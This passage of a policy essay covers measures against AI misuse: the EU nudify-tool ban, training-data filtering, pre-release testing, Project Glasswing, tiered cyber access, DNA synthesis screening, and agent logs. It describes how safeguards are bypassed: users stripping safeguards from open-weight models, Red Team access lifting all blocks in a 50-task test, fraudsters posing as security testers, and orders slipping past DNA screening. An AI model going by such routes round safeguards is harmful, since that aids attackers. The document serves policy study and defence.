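The European Parliament approved a ban on such tools in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The ban, part of the amended AI Act, took effect on 2 December and covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, it prohibits selling these systems, putting them into service and using them.

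According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers tools built for this purpose and also systems whose providers could reasonably foresee such images, if users can reproduce them because the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A general chatbot like Grok could therefore fall under it.

Releasing a tool under a free licence is no defence, but someone who makes these images at home probably falls outside the act because the use is personal. It is unclear whether an add-on file counts as an AI system, since it does nothing without a model. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and that companies can still export systems the EU prohibits.

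In February 2025, the British government introduced a bill that included an offence of possessing, creating or distributing an AI tool designed to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The ban on possession targets private copies. Like New Jersey's ban on possessing printed-gun files, it would probably be most useful when police find a copy while searching for something else. Because the offence covers only tools designed to make such images, it doesn't apply to people who have an ordinary image model, but it also doesn't cover a general model that someone misuses.

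### Casual users and people who already have the files

Many people who cause this harm are not experts. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of students using undressing tools on classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries. A student who can't find a working app, or can't pay for it, may well give up. Forums are a poor substitute. In the one the researchers studied, only 3.7% of 26,523 requests received an image or other resource in reply. The software that classified the posts probably missed some replies, but most people who asked seem to have got nothing.

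Pressure on websites, app stores and payment companies probably prevents some abuse, even though determined users get around it. Likeness models are harder to find on the large sharing site that banned them, and undressing services have lost some of their websites. The evidence on advertising is weaker. Meta's lawsuit made open promotion riskier for one company, but promoters were still posting links on discussion sites in late 2025.

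Some forum users learn to make the images themselves. Of the 172 named users who posted them, 71 had first appeared in another role, and 40 of those 71 had previously interacted with someone who shared guides or files. Once users have a model and the add-on files, they no longer need a website, an app store or a card payment. Nobody has measured how much people use these private copies, and there is no good reason to think that use has fallen.

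Removing a published image doesn't depend on controlling the tool that made it. A victim can ask a platform to take the image down whether it came from a hosted chatbot or a copy of a model on someone's laptop. But she has to know that the image exists, and Cui and colleagues found that images of people who weren't celebrities rarely left the discussion where they first appeared, so she may never find out.

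## Choosing measures before and after release

Once people had downloaded a gun design or a likeness model, governments could do little about their copies. A developer can partly avoid this problem by acting while it still has the only copy. After release, regulators can restrict something people need besides the files, or make likely targets harder to harm. The earlier cases tested few of these measures, so there is less evidence for them.

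### Training data and built-in safeguards

The first chance to limit an open-weight model comes before training. If the developer leaves out texts that would help someone make a biological weapon, the model won't contain that knowledge for a user to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered this way. The models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, but this largely failed.

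The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt, as people do when they give an agent a playbook. Filtering also works better for biology than for hacking, because a model can't become good at programming without learning much of what an intruder needs.

Developers can also try to build safeguards that survive further training. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say it is far too early to dismiss these methods, though they acknowledge critics who say the methods either weaken useful abilities or fail under attack. For now, a regulator should probably assume that users can remove a model's safeguards, since Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models without them.

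### Testing before release

Outside testers can find out what a model could do if misused, and the developer can then change it or keep it private. The testers need access and time, and someone must be willing or able to stop the release. The British and American agencies that tested Kimi K3 could not stop Moonshot from publishing it.

A developer can also test its own model for misuse. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 and trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks. This is a sensible test for open weights because users can do the same. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

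Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's baseline for comparison shifts as developers release more capable models. If every developer compares its model with the most capable one already public, a series of releases that each add little danger can add a lot in total. They propose shared thresholds, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In their July 2025 report, they found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer may publish weights.

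### Project Glasswing

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a model can give defenders access first. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, in June, so the first partners had a head start of about two months.

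Flaws proved easier to find than to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. But maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to slow down. Companies fixing their own code were faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic tool, which used a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

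By autumn, people disagreed about how much the project had achieved, partly because the published counts measure different things.

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Verified flaws found through Glasswing, April to July | At least 129,000 |
| Possible flaws in open-source software, as of 2 November | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 5,087 |
| Open-source flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |
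| Open-source flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

The first figure comes from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and Anthropic based it on a survey of only some partners. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard counts 629 patches. That is about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, who can't be expected to fix flaws they haven't been told about. Neither percentage includes fixes that partners made in their own products.

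The partners' fixes could be Project Glasswing's main achievement, but outsiders can't check them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. He also denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also notes that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because dangerous flaws would also go mostly unexploited if a project got them fixed before attackers learned of them. The complaint about wasted effort is stronger. Cornelißen recounts that the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found only one minor flaw.

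### What a two-month head start is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much early access might help. Suppose an open-weight model matches a new hosted model four to seven months after the hosted model's release, as in the British tests of hacking ability. Suppose also that, as owners install patches, the share of systems still exposed to the flaws these models can find halves every three months.

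Share still exposed = 0.5^(months of patching ÷ 3)

| | Open-weight model arrives after 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Patching starts at public release | 40% | 20% |
| Patching starts two months earlier | 25% | 12.5% |
| Patching starts at release but exposure halves every two months | 25% | 9% |

Two months' early access therefore cuts the number of exposed systems by a little over a third, regardless of when the open-weight model is released. Faster patching cuts it by at least as much. Experience from Glasswing also suggests that patching is now the main constraint, so funding maintainers may help more than a longer head start. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

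The calculation assumes that defenders get the model two months sooner. If the developer instead delays the public release of a finished model by two months, defenders gain extra time before the open-weight version appears only if rivals are delayed too. Rivals who learn by studying the public model will be delayed, but those who make progress independently will publish when they would have anyway.

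Patching is also less regular in practice. Some owners update within a day, while some machines in hospitals and factories may never get a patch. Publishing a patch can show attackers where the flaw is, which makes the owners who update last less safe.

### Staged access and unpublished playbooks

In October 2026, Anthropic divided access for security professionals into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is open only to a small set of verified organisations.

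The Hacker News reports a test of these safeguards on 50 attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Preventing misuse by Red Team users therefore depends on the company vetting customers properly and noticing misuse later. The spies who used Claude in 2025 posed as security testers, so lying on an application is an obvious way to try to get Red Team Access.

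Strict vetting also leaves out some defenders. According to *Real time cyber safeguards*, independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access as individuals, while organisations on Anthropic's business plans can apply for any tier. The safeguards may stop a lone maintainer from checking whether a flaw is exploitable.

Authors can stage access to playbooks in the same way. On request, Anthropic gives qualifying customers' security teams the skill files and scanning framework it developed with Glasswing partners. Cisco instead published a specification that helps anyone build a system like its own. No evidence yet shows which approach leaves more systems secure.

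Withholding publication is most useful for the few expert playbooks that agents can't write themselves. It protects nobody once another author publishes an equally good playbook, and attackers can write their own. But publication can't be undone, so an author who is unsure whether to publish loses little by first sharing the playbook with people who can fix the flaws it exploits.

### Synthetic DNA: public knowledge and a controlled input

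Anyone can look up the genomes of many dangerous viruses online. But building one of these viruses almost always requires synthetic DNA, which about 200 companies worldwide sell in gene-length pieces, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. For two decades, most suppliers that ran these checks did so voluntarily.

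Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested voluntary screening in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, and it did badly. With law enforcement's knowledge, they placed orders with 38 suppliers for pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus or the toxin ricin. Thirty-six shipped them, and only one of those asked for proof of authorisation. The researchers later retested eight American suppliers, whom police were expected to have spoken to by then, and all eight shipped again.

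The orders were legal, and several suppliers said they had recognised the sequences but would lose customers if they delayed such orders. The practices tested date from October 2023, according to an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, so some suppliers may have improved since.

A legal duty seems to work better. After France publicised its rules on DNA from dangerous organisms in 2024, Edison and colleagues saw a marked rise in screening among companies serving French researchers. Some of these companies had previously turned down free screening tools.

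Screening can help even if some suppliers don't take part. IFP, an American think tank, modelled how the benefit changes with the share of suppliers that screen. It found almost no benefit when only a small minority screened, but the benefit rose quickly once more than 50–60% did. IFP recommends a target of 80%. These results depend on the model's assumption that would-be attackers can't tell which suppliers screen.

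On 5 November 2026, the US government issued its first DNA screening policy with outside verification and penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers or risk losing funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the rules for machines that make DNA inside a laboratory apply only to new machines.

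Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the policy may still lead suppliers abroad to adopt screening to keep American customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already bought a better screening tool for this reason.

### Identity checks for computing power

For the largest open-weight models, rented hardware is the closest equivalent of synthetic DNA. Cloud companies could check their hardware customers, as DNA suppliers do, and keep records for investigators. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies in January 2024. Nobody has run a test like the DNA one to see whether cloud companies would notice a suspicious customer.

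The checks could be cheap. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer who orders DNA cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which had similar or better accuracy. Cloud companies also have fewer customers for very large machines than for ordinary servers.

But a cloud company that checks identity knows less about a customer than a DNA supplier does, because the supplier also sees what the customer is ordering. An attacker can find out which cloud companies ask for identification by trying to open accounts, so partial coverage would probably deter less than IFP's model suggests. Attackers can also get around the check by using stolen identities or going through resellers.

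### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

An agent identifier shows a website which agent is visiting and, ideally, who is responsible for it. A log records what the agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed both, along with real-time monitoring. Developers would have to build these measures in, and websites would have to check the identifiers.

Few developers had done so by the end of 2025. Fraudsters can remove the identifier from an open-source agent, so identifiers stop them only if banks and other services refuse agents without one. Those services would then also turn away some honest users, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

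Logs are more useful to victims. Hugging Face used its own logs to reconstruct the July 2026 break-in. An attacker can delete the logs on their own computer, but not those the target keeps somewhere safe.

Incident reports can warn other potential victims. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Anthropic disclosed the two Claude hacking cases of 2025 voluntarily, but a legal duty could reveal cases that a company would rather hide. An attack run on a private copy would still stay hidden unless the victim noticed and reported it. Companies may also report less if they expect every report to lead to a lawsuit.

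### Civil liability and insurance

Civil liability makes whoever could have prevented harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to take precautions. Unlike criminal charges, it doesn't require proof that a developer meant to help a criminal. Legislators and courts decide who owes a duty of care. Insurers can then charge more careful companies lower premiums, for example if they require a person to approve an agent's payments.

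The evidence so far is mostly about what insurers are willing to cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, launched in 2025 to insure agents that meet its security standard. If exclusions become common, many firms will use agents without cover, so premiums will do little to make them careful. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on.

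Liability works best against firms that have money and can be found. A volunteer who publishes an agent framework couldn't pay for the losses of a hospital harmed by its use, and a thief who uses the framework won't buy insurance. Making the volunteer liable would probably end many useful projects and compensate few victims. It is usually better to hold the company that sells or uses the agent liable, because it can afford insurance and decides what the agent may do.

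### Protecting likely targets

Organisations can also protect themselves against agents whose makers and users they will never identify. In its May update, Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as requiring more than a password to log in and hardening default settings. One bank taking part in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email and made spoof phone calls. To catch forged invoices, a firm can phone the supplier on a known number before paying into a new account. This check works whether a person or an agent wrote the invoice.

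The people under attack bear the cost of protection. A large bank can pay for it, but a village clinic may have nobody who knows how to install it. Governments can help by paying for upgrades or requiring software companies to make secure settings the default. Even so, protecting millions of small targets will take years.

### Limiting spread or building resilience

People who study these measures disagree about which should come first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and requiring safeguards on hosted models. They compare this with controls on the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where one successful attack could be catastrophic.

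In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, by contrast, expect limits on the spread of AI capabilities to become harder to maintain, because the falling cost of building a model with a given capability will let more people build one. They argue that society therefore needs ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, similarly argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that as the necessary computing power shrinks, governments could keep a capability scarce only by monitoring a growing number of ordinary computers. She proposes using the time before the capability spreads to prepare.

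In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limiting the spread of AI makes society more fragile, because it concentrates power in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They also doubt that a model can reliably refuse harmful work, since a request often doesn't reveal what the result is for. A request for a persuasive email could come from a salesman or a fraudster, and an email provider that sees the same message go to 10,000 strangers can judge which is more likely better than the agent that wrote it.

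Much of the disagreement depends on how fast defenders can respond. A software company can fix a flaw in weeks and send the patch to millions of machines, so a delay of several months is valuable and permanent secrecy is unnecessary. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. IFP notes that poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage against COVID-19. The case for limiting spread is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for most hacking, though attacks on machines that owners rarely patch are closer to biological weapons in this respect.

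The two sides' proposals overlap. Toner's plan needs a gap between hosted and open-weight models, and the weight security that Hendrycks and his co-authors want would help preserve that gap. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on spread. DNA screening also fits both views, because it restricts a physical input while leaving the knowledge public. The two sides mainly disagree about models that millions of people would find useful but a few could use to cause serious harm. One side would delay publication of these models, while the other would usually accept it and focus on defence.

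### The cost of acting too early

Early restrictions can turn out to be unnecessary. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it for fake news and spam. It released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers had to wait nine months for a model that was very weak by today's standards. A similar delay today could keep a model from a company that needs it to investigate a break-in. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for such an investigation.

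A mistaken rule is also harder to reverse than a mistaken delay. Companies organise around it, and those that can afford to comply may come to favour it because it keeps out smaller rivals. Rules can also be based on the wrong measure. A threshold based on computing power, like those in the EU and the abandoned American export rule, will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing power.

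Some measures would be much more burdensome than others if the danger never came. Secure default settings and well-kept logs would still help against ordinary thieves. IFP cites a British estimate that mandatory DNA screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. That estimate depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is, which nobody knows well, and IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Licensing every capable open-weight model would be far more burdensome if the fear proved wrong, because it would delay harmless releases too.

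A government can limit unnecessary restrictions by deciding in advance which test result would trigger one, and allowing the release of models that don't reach it. For example, it could require a developer to give defenders two months' early access only if its model can complete a simulated network intrusion without human help. Officials would need to review the trigger often, because a capability that is alarming this year may be available in a free model next year.
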